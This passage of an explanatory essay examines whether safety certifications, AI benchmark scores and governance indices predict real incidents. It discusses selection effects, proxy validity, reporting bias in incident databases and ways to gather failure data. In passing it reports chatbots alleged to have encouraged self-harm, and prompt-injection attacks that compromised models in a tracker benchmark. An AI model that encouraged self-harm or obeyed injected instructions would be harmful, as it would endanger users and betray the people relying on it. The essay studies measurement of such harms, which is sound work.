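To separate selection from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked similarly likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose a typical factory has 10 injuries a year, while factories about to be certified have 8. That difference is due to selection. If injuries then fall from 8 to 6 at the certified factories and from 8 to 7.5 at their matches, the estimated effect of certification is 1.5 fewer injuries a year, or 20% of the 7.5 expected without it.

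A hospital choosing a supplier benefits from both, because certified suppliers are safer on average either way. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory should count only the effect, because the requirement would also cover careless firms that now don't seek certification. Even the 20% might not hold for those firms if they did only what the auditor checked.

The design cannot rule out that other changes made at the same time explain the result. For example, a factory might hire a better safety manager who both prevents injuries and applies for the certificate. Studies in other countries have reached less favourable conclusions about OHSAS 18001. The American result is an average, so it does not establish that two certified factories are equally safe or that both reach any particular level of safety. Still, it is good evidence that certifying a process can go with better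 outcomes.

### From a benchmark score to harm

Many AI safety scores measure harm much less directly than injury records do. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks their designers had defined in advance, such as known tricks for getting a forbidden answer, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 (79%), so an insult and instructions for a weapon may each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

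Yu and colleagues argue that benchmarks lose validity because they measure harm through a series of proxies, any of which can fail to track it. A designer writes prompts to represent dangerous situations, treats the model's answers as a sign of how it will behave in use, and has a grader turn those answers into a number. For instance, a medical assistant could refuse 99% of dangerous requests in a test and still injure patients by giving wrong doses in reply to ordinary questions. Sixty-eight percent of the benchmarks use single-turn exchanges, so they would also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

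Even when every step holds, the rate of harm depends on how often people make dangerous requests as well as on the benchmark failure rate. In one of the researchers' illustrations, systems with similar scores have deployment risks that differ by a factor of ten once this frequency is included. Suppose two assistants each fail on 5% of dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous for the first assistant and one in 10,000 for the second, they will give 50 and 5 harmful answers per million requests. An outcome test of this benchmark should therefore count failures per dangerous request. Counting failures per request of any kind would make the first assistant look ten times worse, although both handle dangerous requests equally well.

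The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is a reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety, but to learn whether higher scores go with fewer failures, researchers would also need to know how often models with weaker scores failed in the same setting.

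### No test of governance scores

There appears to be no published study of whether AI developers or products with higher governance scores go on to have fewer incidents. The nearest comparison uses a ranking of risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, which relies on expert votes to list the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared the expert ranking with publicly reported incidents and found weak agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20 and a margin of error that included zero. The experts may have misjudged the risks, or they may know of problems that never reach public records.

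Other work assumes this link. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which AI providers have a 20% base chance of an incident in each round, and that chance varies with how much they devote to safety. Such a model can be used to study what would follow if safety work prevented incidents, but it cannot show that safety work prevents them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) provides some data for a test, since it records both safety disclosures and known problems for 30 agents. Eight had known incidents or reported security concerns. These included Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety fields, and Manus, which tied for last with information in only one. With so few cases, the index cannot establish a relationship in either direction, and its safety fields record disclosures, which are not the same as controls.

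### Incidents at the highest-scoring companies

The highest-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for July 2026 also have some of the best-known problems, though this alone doesn't establish how scores relate to failures. Anthropic (2.66 out of 4.3), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) scored highest, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a product among the eight agents with known problems. The Future of Life Institute also describes a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and others, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. Anthropic's chief executive, asked about his company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how its system had been used.

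Meta came fourth in the index, with a score of 1.32. In an earlier count of entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, its social network Facebook had the second-most incidents among companies that deploy AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 39 incidents for Tesla, 36 for Facebook, 28 for Google, 21 for Amazon and 20 for OpenAI.

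A critic could conclude that the index rewards policies and publications that do little to prevent harm. For example, ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. On this reading, high scores reflect good documentation, so the incidents are unsurprising.

The leading companies may instead have more known incidents because more people use their products, more researchers test them, and the companies disclose more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found the most extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, while the developers of 25 of its 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Disclosure also varies among large companies. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Meta for suppressing dissent, which could keep some of its failures out of the record.

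Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a count cannot decide between these readings. It combines three quantities:

known incidents = uses × incidents per use × share that become known

Suppose a high-scoring developer has 16 known incidents in 10 million uses. If 80% of its incidents become known, it really had 20, or 2 per million uses. A low-scoring developer has one known incident, which is compatible with very different rates:

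| Low scorer's uses | Share of its incidents that become known | Its incidents per million uses | Compared with the high scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 20% | 10 | Five times worse |
| 500,000 | 100% | 2 | The same |
| 5 million | 100% | 0.2 | Ten times better |

The second reading is probably right about the raw counts, since these companies differ greatly in use and disclosure. That removes an argument against the scores, but nobody has shown that the high scorers have fewer incidents per use.

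Public databases add their own distortions. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports favour dramatic events covered in English, which could make the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index appear to have fewer failures than they do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, categorise and report incidents inconsistently. Researchers also have to decide which entries are relevant. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) kept 1,123 entries from the AI Incident Database after a first screening, then reduced these to 480 in two more rounds of review by removing scams, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit its research question.

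A single disclosure can also greatly change a count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Of the twelve matching entries for 2025, only six described individual people. Three others were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that published no such figure would look far safer. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise in recorded AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. For the same reason, this rise does not establish that AI became more dangerous per use.

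The AI Safety Index is also hard to test as a predictor of failures because incidents already affect its scores. One indicator covers major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, and another covers how companies report serious incidents. A failure can therefore lower a company's score, and an honest report of it can raise the score again. A fair test would leave out both indicators and count only incidents after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

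### Collecting the missing data

Current reporting laws will not supply the failure records. Mengesha and colleagues write that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to several authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. They describe the California and New York laws as covering only a few developers and the most serious events, also without requiring public disclosure.

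Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precisely worded question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and over what period. A certifier might ask, "How many hospital prescriptions checked by a certified assistant each year contain a serious error that the assistant missed?" If the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100, the researchers recommend giving no estimate.

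Their method compares the same harm in two periods, so a reporting bias that stays constant largely cancels out. A certifier could use it to check whether a developer's incidents per use fall after its score rises, much as the OHSAS 18001 study followed workplaces before and after certification. But the bias may change, because a developer that improves its monitoring will earn a higher score and also notice more of its own failures. Its recorded incidents could then rise while its systems become safer. Hospitals should therefore count the failures themselves, by checking a random sample of prescriptions in the same way for every system.

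Insurers could also run the test if they shared incident data, used evaluation scores to set premiums, and tracked customers' AI usage with model providers' help, as Trout and colleagues propose. An insurer would then have a score from before the policy began, a record of claims and a measure of exposure. Claims leave out uninsured harms, though. Trout and colleagues also point out that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, so a relationship found in last year's claims may not hold for this year's agents.

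Researchers could begin with public behavioural scores. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks in December 2026. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Researchers could save these scores now and compare them with prompt-injection incidents over the next year.

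If a gap that wide carried over to real use, the test would need far fewer incidents. With equal use of both models, a tenfold difference in incident rates would show up after roughly a dozen incidents, compared with about 70 for a twofold difference. But use is hard to measure. Google can count requests to Gemini on its own servers, but companies can run Nemotron, an open model, on their own machines, so researchers would need those companies to share their logs.
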